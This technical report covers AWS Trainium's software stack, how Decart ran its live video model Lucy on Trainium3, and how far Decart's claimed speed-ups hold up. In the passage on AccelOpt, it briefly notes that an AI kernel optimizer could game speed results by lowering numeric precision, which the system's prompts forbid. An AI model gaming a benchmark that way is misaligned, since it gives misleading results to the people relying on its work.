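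That may explain why Chen, Shan and Gao were more positive a month later. They wrote that software had been a huge challenge for Trainium but no longer was. In their main inference test, they replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on a Trainium3 server running vLLM. They found that its response times were competitive, though the wait for the first token could be improved.

A company that only wants to serve an existing model can use vLLM without writing PyTorch code. AWS launched its current vLLM plug-in in July 2026, a version for video and other media in September, and a preview of SGLang for Trainium in November. The plug-ins add functions such as batching users' requests and managing the KV cache. AWS says its October release served the language model GPT-OSS-120B with up to 2.5 times the throughput of the August release. Even as a best case, a gain of that size in two months suggests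 that the earlier software left much of the hardware idle.

### Writing kernels in NKI

The Neuron Kernel Interface (NKI), a Python-based language for writing kernels, gives programmers more control by letting them specify where data goes in memory and which instructions each engine runs. A developer can write a single slow operation in NKI and leave the rest of the model to the compiler. In April 2026, AWS moved NKI out of beta and added a simulator that lets developers test kernels without a Trainium chip (AWS, 2026). AWS says it also publishes the NKI compiler's source code and a library of finished kernels.

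Programmers use the Neuron Explorer profiler to find slow spots. It shows on a timeline when each engine was working or idle, and links the activity to lines of source code. If the Tensor Engine keeps stopping during DMA transfers, for example, the programmer can try loading the next tiles earlier. Chen and Patel considered the profiler much better than Nvidia's or AMD's.

How much NKI speeds up a program depends on how well the compiler has already optimized it. At Amazon's re:Invent conference in December 2025, Joe Rowell of Poolside, which trains its own AI models, said that the company normally uses NKI for "the last 10% of performance", according to an automatic transcript posted by Kazuya in *Break through AI performance and cost barriers with AWS Trainium*. He also described starting from PyTorch code that was "maybe 80% of the way there" and improving it step by step. Going from 90%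 to 100% makes a program 11% faster, and going from 80% to 100% makes it 25% faster.

Rowell was speaking as a partner at Amazon's event, and his figures were rough estimates. He said he sometimes needed Annapurna's help to find the last improvements, and he advised other companies to work with AWS when they move to Trainium.

The gap is larger in Amazon's figures from the same month. Patel and colleagues report AWS's claim that compiled PyTorch code reached 43% MFU when training ordinary language models in 16-bit numbers, while code with handwritten NKI kernels reached about 60%, which would make it about 40% faster. For models that use only some of their weights for each token, AWS claimed 20–30% with the compiler and more than 40% with NKI. These figures are for training, whereas Rowell was talking mainly about inference, and both accounts predate the 2026 compiler releases. Patel and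 colleagues expected the compiler to catch up gradually, but handwritten kernels to stay ahead on the newest kinds of models.

### Kernels from outside Amazon

Song and colleagues, who were outside Amazon, developed a method that was ultimately 1.35 times as fast on average as AWS's own NKI kernel for matrix multiplication. It made whole language models run 1.21 times as fast on average. The second figure is lower because the method speeds up only some of a model's layers. The two averages are consistent if those layers originally took about two thirds of the running time.

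The gain came partly from better code and partly from compressing the weights. The researchers replaced each large matrix with two smaller ones, then trained the model a little further to restore its accuracy. They tested the method on the first-generation Trainium, whose cores have 24 MiB of SBUF, compared with 32 MiB on Trainium3, so the best division of the work may be different on the newer chip.

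Other researchers are trying to automate the work. *AccelOpt* (2025) presents a system in which language models improve NKI kernels. The system's prompts list the chip's limits, such as the maximum of 128 partitions in a tile, and forbid lower precision than the original kernel used. Without that rule, a model could make a kernel faster just by rounding numbers more coarsely. *Axon* (2026) describes a superoptimizer, a program that searches for faster versions of a calculation that give the same result.

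Amazon has started to offer similar help. AWS's *Neuron Agentic Development* (2026) introduced AI agents that write, debug and profile NKI kernels. Later releases added tools for moving models from the Hugging Face library to vLLM on Trainium and for finding the operation that slows a model down.

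## How did Decart and Annapurna Labs make a live video model run on Trainium?

Decart ran entirely on Nvidia GPUs until the summer of 2025. Then an Amazon representative approached Dean Leitersdorf at a conference, and Decart agreed to test Trainium, according to Calcalist's *A two-year-old Israeli unicorn is quietly stress-testing Amazon’s AI future*. The engineers spent months on the work, first on Trainium2 and then on Trainium3, according to Decart's announcement, as reported in TechBriefly's *Decart partners with AWS to boost real-time video AI capabilities* (2025).

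Amazon invited Leitersdorf to demonstrate the result at its re:Invent conference in December 2025 and gave him 26 days' notice. He told Calcalist that preparations began 12 days before the show and that the live demo had 16 backup systems. He also said that Decart had become one of the largest customers for Amazon's AI chips, after Anthropic.

Lucy 2 followed on 26 January 2026, running on Trainium3, according to The Decoder's *Decart's Lucy 2.0 transforms live video in real time using text prompts*. In May, Decart described a partnership with AWS that included a commercial agreement and joint marketing to AWS customers. The sources don't make clear when those customers could get Lucy through Bedrock, Amazon's service for using AI models. TechBriefly wrote in December that they already could, but Leitersdorf said "soon" in a statement on AWS's customer page. The May announcement mentions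 only Decart's own interface.

Most of what is public about the engineering comes from a second re:Invent talk, by Decart's chief scientist, Orian Leitersdorf. He named four techniques: keeping intermediate results in SRAM, exchanging data between cores while they compute, writing kernels in NKI, and using the profiler to find idle time. The automatic transcript posted by Kazuya has some garbled words, but Decart's posts support several of the main points.

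### One frame at a time

Lucy changes a live video based on a text prompt or a reference picture. According to Orian Leitersdorf, a convolutional neural network first encodes the camera frame. A diffusion model then generates the new frame in several passes, guided by the encoded frame and the prompt. A decoder turns the result into a picture. A KV cache carries information from earlier generated frames into each pass, so that a jacket the model has turned red stays the same red.

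NVIDIA's *Autoregressive Video Gen* compares this kind of loop to the way a language model writes text. Both add to a sequence step by step and keep a cache of what came before. The video model does more work at each step because it needs several diffusion passes and a decoder.

Other live video models, such as Krea Realtime, which has 14 billion weights, generate frames in blocks of several at a time. Krea Realtime reaches 11 frames per second on one Nvidia B200 GPU with four passes, according to a blog post by the developer shauray8. A model that works in blocks can't respond to a new movement until it has finished the current block. Lucy can respond in the next frame, but it has to finish each frame before the next is due, which leaves 33 milliseconds at 30 frames per second and 10 milliseconds at 100.

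Some video systems avoid such a deadline by working on several frames at once. GeekRadar's *Why Amazon wants Decart's software for Trainium, in milliseconds* (2026) explains that they can deliver frames at a steady rate even if each one takes a long time. This would not work well for Lucy. In Decart's published design for MirageLSD, Lucy's forerunner, the model needs each finished frame as an input for the next. The encoder could prepare the next camera frame early, and the decoder could finish the previous one late, but all the diffusion passes for a frame must fit in the interval between frames.

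Feeding frames back into the model causes two other problems. The first is that the cache keeps growing. *Fast Autoregressive Video Diffusion and World Models with Temporal Cache Compression* describes how this slows such models and uses more memory as a stream continues. MirageLSD used only a limited window of past frames, which keeps speed and memory use constant but makes the model forget what happened earlier.

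The second problem is drift. Each frame inherits the flaws of earlier ones, and the picture eventually breaks down. Dean Leitersdorf told the Wall Street Journal, in remarks quoted by TechBriefly, that Trainium let Decart run a bigger model that "doesn't crash quickly". However, Decart had already reported unlimited generation in July 2025, before it used Trainium, with kernels written for Nvidia's Hopper chips. It credited a training method that deliberately damages earlier frames so that the model learns to correct errors.

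### How much work fits into 10 milliseconds

Decart has not stated Lucy 2's size or its number of passes, so this example assumes the model from the earlier sections. That model has 5 billion weights and 25 layers, and it makes four passes per frame. Each frame has 3,600 patches, and each layer represents a patch by 4,096 numbers. The KV cache covers eight earlier frames.

Decart has not said which number format Lucy 2 used on Trainium, but 8-bit is more likely than 16-bit. Decart was aiming for 100 frames a second on Trainium3, up from 40 on Trainium2. AWS rates Trainium3 at 671 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 667 trillion for Trainium2, while the 8-bit rate almost doubled.

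Reading the weights once from HBM takes about a millisecond:

5 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 4.9 × 10¹² bytes per second ≈ 1.0 millisecond

Nine passes would fit into 10 milliseconds if that were the only work, but the arithmetic takes much longer. Besides the 36 trillion operations on the weights, the chip compares each patch with every patch in the current frame and the eight earlier frames, which adds about 48 trillion more.

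| Work in one pass, on one Trainium3 chip | Time at full rated speed |
|---|---|
| Reading the weights from HBM | 1.0 ms |
| Reading the KV cache from HBM | 1.2 ms |
| Multiplying patches by weights | 14.3 ms |
| Comparing patches (attention) | 19.0 ms |

The chip can read from memory while it calculates, so a pass takes about 33 milliseconds. A single chip could therefore complete one pass per frame at 30 frames a second, but not at 100. Attention accounts for more than half of the arithmetic, which fits Decart's statement that attention dominates its model's computation.

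Four passes take 133 milliseconds on one chip. Several chips have to share the work on every pass, because each frame depends on the one before it and the chips can't work on different frames at the same time. Sixteen chips could finish a frame in 8.3 milliseconds if they ran at their full rated speed. To meet the 10-millisecond deadline, they would have to average at least 83% of that speed. That leaves 1.7 milliseconds per frame to cover the time the Tensor Engines spend waiting and the computing time for the encoder and decoder.

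### Keeping intermediate results in SRAM

Orian Leitersdorf said that the delay of moving data to and from high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had been one of Decart's biggest problems. Unless the kernels are fused, the chip writes each layer's intermediate results, called activations, to HBM and reads them back after every step.

With ten round trips per layer, the example model makes 1,000 of them per frame. Splitting the model over 16 chips shortens the transfers, because each chip moves a sixteenth of the data, but it does not reduce the fixed delay on each trip. If that delay were two microseconds and the chip could do nothing else in the meantime, the delays alone would take 2 milliseconds, more than the 1.7 milliseconds available.

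Decart removed these trips by keeping the activations in SRAM throughout. Leitersdorf said this is impossible when a chip divides its SRAM into many small pieces, as GPUs do. Each of Trainium3's eight cores has a single 32 MiB block of SRAM. In its statement for AWS, Decart also credited the chip's "efficient memory hierarchy".

According to the transcript, Decart could "completely avoid HBM" for the entire model. For a model of the assumed size, that could be true only of the activations, because one chip has only 256 MiB (about 268 MB) of SRAM.

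| Data in the example | Size | Compared with one chip's SRAM |
|---|---|---|
| Activations passed from one layer to the next | 15 MB | 5% |
| Activations at the widest point of a layer | 59 MB | 22% |
| Weights of one layer | 201 MB | 75% |
| KV cache of one earlier frame | 737 MB | 2.7 times as large |
| KV cache of eight earlier frames | 5,900 MB | 22 times as large |
| All the weights | 5,000 MB | 19 times as large |

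The activations fit easily in SRAM, but the weights don't, since even 16 chips have only 4.3 gigabytes of it in total. The chips must therefore fetch weights and cached frames from HBM during every pass. This need not slow them down, because software can predict exactly which weights come next and load them early. Software can't load activations early, because they don't exist until the previous step has finished.

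Each attention head in a model scores every pair of patches separately, so with 32 heads, one layer of the example produces 3.7 billion scores. These would not fit into SRAM at once, so the kernel has to calculate them in small groups, use each group immediately and discard it.

### Exchanging data while the cores compute

Sharing a pass among 16 chips creates a new source of delay, because each chip needs results from the others. Decart divided the work using tensor parallelism and context parallelism.

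Tensor parallelism splits every weight matrix across a group of chips or cores. Each one reads only its own share of the weights and calculates part of the result, but the group has to exchange activations in every layer to combine the parts.

In context parallelism, each chip handles some of the picture's patches. It can do most of its work alone, but in the attention step it has to compare its patches with those on the other chips. The chips therefore send each other their keys and values, the numbers that represent the patches in this comparison. The KV cache stores the keys and values for earlier frames.

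Neither method is ideal for all the work. With context parallelism alone, each of the 16 chips would handle 225 patches but still have to read all the weights. It would do 450 operations per byte of weights, slightly below the 514 needed to keep a Trainium3 chip busy. Dividing some of the matrices among the chips as well would reduce the weights each chip has to read. Decart has not explained how it combined the two methods or how many chips it used for a stream.

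In the example, the exchanges take up at least about two thirds of the time to spare. The keys and values of a new frame come to 29 megabytes per layer, and each of the 16 chips must receive 28 megabytes from the others. AWS gives each chip a bandwidth of 2.56 terabytes per second to other chips, so this takes at least 11 microseconds. Over 25 layers and four passes, it adds up to at least 1.1 milliseconds per frame.

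Decart hid this delay by running the exchanges at the same time as the arithmetic. For instance, a chip could compare its patches with the cached frames while the new frame's keys and values are still arriving. Decart had done the same on Nvidia GPUs, but Trainium runs the exchanges on separate collective cores, which leaves the compute engines free.

The connections between chips also became faster with Trainium3. Colin Brace, a vice president at Annapurna Labs, explained the change in the same session, according to Kazuya's transcript. Trainium2 chips were linked in a fixed pattern, a torus, while Trainium3 systems use switches that let the chips communicate more directly. Brace said that this cut the delay by up to six times when every chip collects data from all the others, and by up to two times when the chips add up their partial results. Context parallelism relies on the first kind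 of exchange and tensor parallelism on the second. Amazon's *Trainium3 UltraServers now available* (2025) says that one system can connect up to 144 chips.

Orian Leitersdorf said that the exchanges did not affect the speed of the computation. This requires enough memory bandwidth for both the exchanges and the computation, since the incoming data and the weights share the same paths. AWS built traffic shaping into Trainium3 for this situation. It sorts transfers into four classes and controls how much bandwidth each class gets. But according to the same guide, NKI has no command for it yet, so Decart could not have controlled it directly from an ordinary NKI kernel.

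### Writing kernels from a model of the chip

A general compiler has to handle any model, and it may not find a schedule that keeps the activations in SRAM and overlaps every exchange. Decart needed to control both, so it wrote kernels in NKI, which was still in beta.

Orian Leitersdorf said that Decart first modeled the best way to map its neural network onto the hardware, then wrote that plan in NKI. Decart's post on Lucy 2 also describes using a cycle-level model of the chip. Trainium suits this approach because it has no hardware caches. On a chip with caches, the time to fetch a number is harder to predict because it depends on whether a copy is nearby.

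The engineers could thus compare plans on paper before implementing them. One plan might divide a matrix by rows and another by columns, and the two would need different amounts of arithmetic, memory traffic and communication. Since all three can happen at once, the slowest determines how long each step takes.

In his keynote, Dean Leitersdorf said that Decart's models have three parts: a language model that reasons about the scene, a video model, and an encoder that connects the two. These parts usually run one after another, but Decart wrote a megakernel for Trainium that runs all three at once on the same chip. Leitersdorf said that the megakernel fully used both the HBM and the Tensor Engines, which is further evidence that Decart's system did not avoid HBM altogether.

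Running a language model and a video model together makes sense because they need different parts of the chip. In the example, the video model uses HBM for only about 2 of the 33 milliseconds each pass takes on one chip. A language model with 7 billion one-byte weights needs 1.4 milliseconds of HBM time per token and almost no arithmetic, so it could write several tokens during each pass using bandwidth the video model leaves unused.

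Decart has not published a test of the megakernel against separate kernels. The closest public figure comes from Nvidia hardware. *How Many Llamas Can Dance in the Span of a Kernel?* (Spector, Juravsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that a megakernel ran small language models about 50% faster than the best existing inference software when serving one request at a time. Launch overhead matters most in that case, so the gain for a large video model could be smaller.

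### Finding idle time with the profiler

A plan for the chip will contain mistakes, and the total running time does not show where they are. If a frame takes 12 milliseconds instead of 10, the Tensor Engine may be waiting for weights, for another chip, or for the Vector Engine to finish a sum, and each of these delays needs a different fix.

Orian Leitersdorf called the profiler one of the most helpful parts of working with Trainium. Amazon said in the keynote that the chip has dedicated circuits for recording what its engines do, so measuring a program does not slow it down. This is valuable for live video because a program slowed by profiling might miss deadlines it would normally meet.

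Small pauses matter because the same layers run repeatedly. The example model runs 25 layers four times per frame, for a total of 100 layer runs. If the Tensor Engine pauses for 17 microseconds in each run, those pauses use up the whole 1.7 milliseconds. Removing such a pause from the layer's kernel saves that time in all 100 runs.

### Adapting the model to Trainium

Decart said in its May announcement that it had also adapted the model's architecture to Trainium's design, a process it called co-design. It did not list the changes, but the chip's dimensions show which kinds would help.

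The width of a model's layers affects how fast it runs on Trainium, and Decart had already fitted layer widths to GPUs for MirageLSD. In 8-bit mode, Trainium's Tensor Engine can sum over up to 512 numbers in one pass, according to AWS. A layer with 3,200 inputs therefore needs seven passes for each block of results, and the last pass is three quarters empty. Reducing the width by 4%, to 3,072 inputs, cuts this to exactly six full passes, so the multiplication takes 14% less time.

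The number of attention heads affects how evenly several chips can share the work. If 16 chips divide 32 heads, each gets two. A model with 30 heads would do less arithmetic but finish no sooner, because most chips would still have two heads and the others would have to wait.

Decart could also prune the model by setting some weights to zero in a pattern that lets the chip compute faster. AWS rates Trainium3 at 2,517 trillion operations a second for 16-bit matrices with suitably placed zeros, almost four times its ordinary 16-bit speed. Decart used similar hardware support on Nvidia GPUs when it pruned MirageLSD, but it has not said whether it does the same for Lucy on Trainium.

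## How large are the reported speed-ups, and how well are they supported?

The published speed-ups for DOS range from twofold to more than a hundredfold. All of them come from Decart and Amazon, and none is described in enough detail for an outsider to repeat the test.

| Figure | Source | Chip and workload | Baseline | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 80% MFU | Nafea Bshara of Annapurna Labs, in Decart's announcement, May 2026 | Trainium3, Lucy 2 | The chip's rated speed | Number format; whether it refers to training or live use |
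| Twice Trainium2, itself twice as fast as GPUs | Orian Leitersdorf, in Kazuya's transcript, December 2025 | Trainium3, Lucy 2 | "State-of-the-art GPUs" | GPU model, number of chips |
| Up to 4 times the frames, twice the cost efficiency, latency cut from 40 to 10 ms | Dean Leitersdorf, on AWS's customer page, undated | Trainium, live video | "Top GPUs" | GPU model, resolution, quality, prices |
| 30 times the frame rate | Decart's product page, undated | Trainium | "Baseline" | Model and baseline |
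| 8 times the tokens per second | Decart's product page, undated | Google TPU | "Baseline" | Model and baseline |
| 1,500 tokens per second | Decart's product page, undated | gpt-oss-120b | None | Chip, number of users |
| Over 1,600 tokens per second | Decart's announcement, May 2026 | AI agents | "Industry average" of about 200 | Model, chip, origin of the average |
| 14 times typical providers | Decart's Cogito documentation, 2026 | Open language models | About 70 tokens per second | A comparison on the same model |
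| Over 100 times the cost efficiency | Decart's announcement, May 2026 | Not given | None | Nearly everything |

### What 80% MFU means

The 80% MFU figure has the firmest baseline, because Trainium3's rated speeds are public, but the speed it implies depends on the number format, which Bshara did not give. That speed would be about 2,010 trillion useful operations a second at the 8-bit peak of 2,517 trillion, but only 537 trillion at the 16-bit peak of 671 trillion, which is less than the rated speed of a Trainium2.

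The difference determines how many chips a video stream needs. The example model from the previous section does about 84 trillion operations per pass and makes four passes per frame. At 80% MFU, it would need roughly the following:

| Number format | Chips for 30 frames a second | Chips for 100 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 5 | 17 |
| 16-bit | 19 | 63 |

It is also unclear whether Lucy 2 reached 80% utilization during training or while generating video. In Kazuya's transcript, Orian Leitersdorf mentions the figure right after saying that Decart ported its models "to train on Trainium3". He may have meant training, or the transcription software may have gotten the chip's name wrong. High utilization is easier to reach in training, because the chip can process many clips at once and has no deadline for each frame.

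A live stream can leave a chip idle between frames. Suppose a system can generate 100 frames a second but the camera supplies only 30, the rate at which Decart released Lucy 2. The system works 30% of the time, so even if it runs at 80% MFU while working, it averages 24% over the whole stream. Decart could fill the gaps with other users' streams or assign fewer chips to each stream, but it has not said what it does.

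In his keynote, Dean Leitersdorf called the figure "Tensor Core utilization", which may not be the same as MFU. If an engine is busy 90% of the time but its tiles are only 89% full, its MFU is 80%, while its utilization measured by busy time alone is 90%.

Despite these uncertainties, 80% is high. Amazon says the industry considers 40–50% well optimized, and even with handwritten kernels, AWS claimed only about 60% for training ordinary language models on Trainium.

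According to Amazon, the start-up Odyssey matched Decart's reported 80% MFU, using its own world model on Trainium3. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, said that Odyssey did this with minimal help from Amazon. A skilled team can therefore reach 80% without DOS, at least in training. DOS may still save time or support a wider range of models, but the MFU figure does not show either.

A program's starting MFU also limits how much faster it can run through better use of the same chip. Raising MFU from 45% to 80% makes a program about 1.8 times as fast, and even reaching 100% would make it only 2.2 times as fast. A larger speed-up requires a lower starting MFU, a faster chip, smaller number formats or a model that does less arithmetic.

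### Four times as fast as a GPU

The two comparisons with GPUs in the table probably describe the same result, since both amount to a fourfold speed-up. In one, the speed is twice that of a chip that is itself twice as fast as a GPU. In the other, the time per frame falls from 40 milliseconds to 10, which corresponds to going from 25 to 100 frames a second when each frame must be finished before the next can start.

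Decart has not said which GPU took 40 milliseconds. MirageLSD took just under 40 milliseconds on Nvidia's Hopper chips in July 2025, so the GPU may have been an H100. If so, the comparison used an older generation of Nvidia chip, because Nvidia was already selling its Blackwell chips by the time of the re:Invent talks.

Amazon stated the result more firmly than Decart did. In the December 2025 keynote, Dean Leitersdorf said that Decart was "on a path to" four times the frame rate of GPUs. In his statement for AWS, he described "early testing" and gains of "up to" four times. Amazon wrote in its Trainium3 launch text that Decart was "achieving 4x faster frame generation at half the cost of GPUs". It gave no additional measurement with this stronger wording.

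If the Trainium system makes four times as many frames as the GPU system at half the cost per frame, it costs twice as much per hour. Decart may have used more Trainium chips than GPUs or paid more for each Trainium chip, or the two "up to" figures may come from different tests. If the Trainium system did have twice the budget, comparing speed alone would be misleading.

Tests without Decart's software show smaller gains. Yotta Labs, which rents out Trainium capacity, ran six image and video models with its Difflet engine and published the commands it used. *DIFFLET* reports that Trainium3 was between 0.91 and 2.31 times as fast as an H100 per diffusion pass, and between 1.11 and 1.38 times as fast as Trainium2. On the video model Wan 2.1, Trainium3 was 1.25 times as fast as an H100 but 0.61 times as fast as Nvidia's newer B300.

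These results make it unlikely that an ordinary video model would run four times as fast on Trainium3 as on a current GPU. They do not disprove Decart's figure, because Decart designed its model for the chip, whereas Yotta Labs ran existing models. Decart may also have used 8-bit numbers, the format in which Trainium3's lead over Trainium2 is largest.

### Thirty times the frame rate, a hundredth of the cost

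Decart's thirtyfold gain on Trainium was probably measured against poorly optimized code. If the optimized program ran at 80% MFU and did the same arithmetic as the baseline, the baseline ran at just 2.7%.

Such a slow starting point is possible. Yotta Labs cut the time per pass of one video model on Trainium2 from 3,719 milliseconds to 851, a 4.4-fold speed-up, by replacing the standard attention code. Retraining the model to make four passes instead of 30 would have raised the total speed-up to about 33-fold. Decart promises on its product page that "the same model" will run faster, which would rule out such retraining, but it does not explain how it obtained its 30-fold figure.

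The hundredfold cost claim is even harder to assess. Orian Leitersdorf said in his re:Invent talk that a typical video model takes two to three minutes to make a ten-second clip. Generating that clip in ten seconds on the same hardware would cut the cost 12 to 18 times. The remaining factor of six to eight would have to come from elsewhere, such as cheaper chips or a smaller model.

Decart also says that DOS brings live video down to $0.01 per second, or $36 an hour, but doesn't make clear whether this is its own cost or the customer's price. At the July 2026 rates in *DIFFLET*, $36 rents about 16 Trainium2 chips or seven H100s for an hour, so $0.01 per second is cheap only if a stream would otherwise need more hardware than that. If Decart's starting point was a hundred times higher, it was $1 per second, or $3,600 an hour.

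### Processing time and the delay a viewer sees

Decart's latency figures for Lucy differ between sources. In its May announcement, Decart said that Lucy responds to user input in under 30 milliseconds. Its product page lists under 40 milliseconds for editing live video, its Cogito documentation lists under 50 milliseconds for Lucy 2 on Trainium, and its statement for AWS lists 10 milliseconds.

All four could be true, since a frame that takes 10 milliseconds also takes less than 50. They could also refer to different versions of Lucy or different parts of the process. The product page lists both 40 milliseconds and "up to 100 FPS", or one frame every 10 milliseconds. Both can be true if the diffusion passes take up to 10 milliseconds and the rest is encoding and decoding, which can overlap with work on other frames. Decart has not published a breakdown.

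The rate of 100 frames a second is also more than three times the 30 that Decart specifies for Lucy 2 and Lucy 2.5.

These figures leave out part of the delay between a person moving and a viewer seeing the movement. GeekRadar points out that the camera must also capture the image, an encoder may have to compress it, and a screen must display it. The video usually has to cross the internet in both directions as well. Suppose these other steps take 120 milliseconds. Making processing four times as fast, from 40 milliseconds to 10, would then cut the viewer's total delay from 160 milliseconds to 130, or by only 19%.

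The faster processing still helps. A camera at 30 frames a second delivers a frame about every 33 milliseconds, so a system that processes frames one at a time falls behind if each takes 40 milliseconds. If each takes 10 milliseconds, the system finishes about 23 milliseconds before the next frame arrives.

### How the baseline changes the multiple

Decart gets the fourteenfold speed-up it claims for Cogito by comparing different models. It divides its own 1,000 tokens a second by about 70, the speed that Together, a competing provider, publishes for models like Llama 70B. Cogito's listed models do not include Llama.

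A Llama model of that size uses all 70 billion of its weights for each token, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which Cogito does serve, uses only about 5 billion of its 120 billion. When memory bandwidth is the limit and both models use the same number of bytes per weight, the same chip could in principle generate 14 times as many tokens per second for a single user with gpt-oss-120b (70 ÷ 5). The choice of model alone could therefore account for the entire claimed speed-up, but Decart does not say which model reached 1,000 tokens a second. If it was Kimi K2.6, which uses about 32 billion weights per token, the choice of model would account for a factor of 2.2.

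By November 2026, Decart was using a different baseline on Cogito's home page, a "typical fast tier" of 200 tokens a second. Cogito's own speed was still 1,000, but the advantage had shrunk from 14 times to about five. The page's side-by-side demonstration simulates both speeds.

Stronger baselines reduce the advantage further. Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* gives independent speed measurements for providers of gpt-oss-120b. NVIDIA reports that its own software reached 1,000 tokens a second per user with gpt-oss on a B200 GPU. The table compares these speeds with Cogito's 1,000 tokens a second and the 1,500 that Decart reports for gpt-oss-120b.

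| Baseline | Tokens per second | Multiple at 1,000 | Multiple at 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together, Llama 70B class | 70 | 14 | 21 |
| Decart's "typical fast tier" | 200 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Fireworks, gpt-oss-120b | 615 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Nvidia's software, gpt-oss | 1,000 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Cerebras, gpt-oss-120b | 1,652 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Cerebras builds its own very large chips, so its speed is useful for comparing what customers can buy, but not for judging its software. Fireworks and Nvidia are closer comparisons for DOS. On its product page, Decart also promises responses up to three times faster than "leading systems", which fits these measurements better than 14 does.

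Baselines can also go out of date within weeks. NVIDIA says updates to its serving software cut the cost of running gpt-oss-120b from 11 cents to 2 cents per million tokens in two months, at the same speed per user. Comparing the new version with the old one would show a fivefold gain without DOS.

Speed per user also has to be weighed against the number of users a chip serves. Decart's product page plots both for an Nvidia GPU, but does not name the model or define the "market average" used for comparison. Decart has published no such curve for Trainium. Its *Pricing* lists reserved Trainium and Blackwell chips as the hardware for Cogito's ultra-fast tier, but gives no separate speed for either. There is therefore no public figure for how fast DOS runs a language model on Trainium.

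### What outsiders have measured

No independent test of DOS or of Lucy's speed has turned up. Outsiders have measured Cogito, but only its ordinary service.

Decart's *Model catalog* lists that service's limit of 70 tokens a second even for an "ultra-fast" version of Kimi K2.6 on Google's chips. Decart's *GPT-OSS 120B* lists the same speed for the model that the company elsewhere says can reach 1,500 tokens a second. A developer who signs up online therefore gets the speed that Decart used as the baseline for its fourteenfold claim. Decart prices the faster tier separately for each customer, so outsiders cannot compare its cost per token either.

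OpenRouter, a marketplace that sends requests to many providers, measures their speed on real traffic. An unofficial copy of OpenRouter's *MoonshotAI* page from August 2026 lists Decart among 20 providers of Kimi K2.6. The fastest had a median speed of about 155 tokens a second. The copy does not show which provider had which speed, but the fastest provider's output price matched Decart's published price of $3.41 per million tokens, and its input price was almost the same as Decart's. If it was Decart, then Decart's public service led the group only narrowly, since another provider reached 153 tokens a second.

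The same copy includes a check on quality. Kimi K2.6 scored 85.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, when Decart ran it, and 86.4% when its developer, Moonshot AI, did. On TAU-Bench, which tests how well a model uses tools, the scores were 76.0% and 78.1%. Decart's version was close to the original, but these scores don't measure quality in the ultra-fast tier, where there is more temptation to sacrifice it for speed.

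Artificial Analysis lists 18 providers of gpt-oss-120b, but not Decart. Artificial Analysis' tests would be a good way to check Decart's claims. Its *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* describes tests repeated every six hours, with prompts of up to 100,000 tokens and several requests running at once. By November 2026, OpenRouter's *Decart* page listed two newer models served by the company, Kimi K3.1 Pro and GLM 5.3, so outsiders can still measure its ordinary service.

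### A test that would settle the matter

To isolate the effect of DOS, a tester would run the same model with and without it, on the same type and number of chips, and check that the output was equally good. The version without DOS should use the chip maker's best software, including its handwritten kernels. Otherwise the test would mainly measure how poor the default settings are. Both versions should get similar tuning time.

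The tester should first keep the weights, number format and number of passes fixed. Any gain would then come from kernels, compilers and the runtime. In a second round, Decart could prune, retrain or quantize the model, and the tester would measure how much this added speed and reduced quality. For video, people could compare pairs of clips without knowing which system made each one.

For language models, the tester should measure how many tokens each chip produces per second at several fixed speeds per user. SemiAnalysis already publishes such measurements, using open-source serving software. Its *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* reports 44,489 tokens a second on a B200 and 38,497 on AMD's MI355X when each user receives 50 tokens a second. Repeating the B200 test with DOS would allow a direct comparison with the open-source software, and Amazon could arrange the same test on Trainium3.

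A live video test needs a fixed resolution and frame rate, such as Lucy's 1080p at 30 frames a second. GeekRadar suggests counting the frames that arrive late during a busy scene and calculating the cost of those that arrive on time. The tester could also point the input camera at a running clock and use a second camera to film the clock and the output screen together. The difference between the two times shown would be the full delay a viewer sees.

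## How easily can the software move a model between Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips?

Porting a model, or moving it to another kind of chip, requires getting it to run correctly and, separately, getting it to run fast enough to justify the move. Yotta Labs had a video model working on Trainium2 with the standard attention code, but each pass took 4.4 times as long as it did after the company replaced that code.

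Whether a move saves money often depends on how fast the model runs on the new chip. Suppose a Trainium chip costs half as much per hour as the GPU it replaces. If the ported model runs at 40% of its GPU speed, each answer costs 25% more than it did on the GPU. If tuning raises that to 80%, each answer costs 37.5% less than on the GPU.

### From an Nvidia GPU to Trainium

A company might serve a PyTorch language model on Nvidia's B300 GPUs, with a few CUDA kernels of its own and weights stored in NVFP4, Nvidia's four-bit format.

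The PyTorch code is now the easiest part to move. With TorchNeuron, it runs on Trainium after a basic configuration change, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon challenges Nvidia’s software advantage with new tool*. If the code depends on something that only Nvidia offers, such as a specialized attention library, the engineers have to find a replacement or rewrite that part of the model.

The company's own CUDA kernels will not run on Trainium. The engineers can go back to standard PyTorch operations, which give the right answers but lose the kernels' speed. Otherwise, someone has to rewrite the kernels in NKI.

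Translating CUDA programs line by line for Trainium would not work well. A CUDA program describes what each of thousands of threads does, whereas Trainium, according to Chen and colleagues, is built around tiles. To add up a row of numbers, a CUDA kernel might give each thread a few of them, then combine the threads' partial sums in several rounds. Trainium's Vector Engine can sum each of 128 rows with one instruction, so those rounds have no counterpart. The programmer has to work out what the threads compute together, then plan that calculation again for Trainium.

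The model may also need to be split differently across chips. A B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory and a Trainium3 chip has 144, so a 200-gigabyte model that fits on one B300 needs at least two Trainium3 chips. If vLLM supports the model, it splits it automatically once the engineer chooses the number of chips. For a new kind of model, an engineer may have to decide which matrices to split and how to keep the chips from waiting for one another.

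Number formats cause a less visible problem. In NVFP4, each group of 16 numbers shares a scaling factor, which can be a fraction. MXFP4, a four-bit format that Trainium3 accepts, uses groups of 32 and allows only powers of two as factors. Both formats can store 4 or 6 times the factor, but nothing in between. If the largest number in a group is 10, NVFP4 can use a factor of 1.625 and store it as 9.75. In MXFP4, the factor would be 2 and the number would be stored as 8 or 12. Eight-bit numbers would be more accurate, but the weights would take twice as much memory.

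After these changes, the engineers need to check the model's answers. Two correct programs can give slightly different results because a chip rounds its results and the order of additions affects the rounding. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256. Adding 1 to 256 four times leaves 256, while adding the four ones together first gives 260. Chips usually keep running sums at higher precision, so real differences are much smaller. But when two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and therefore the rest of the answer.

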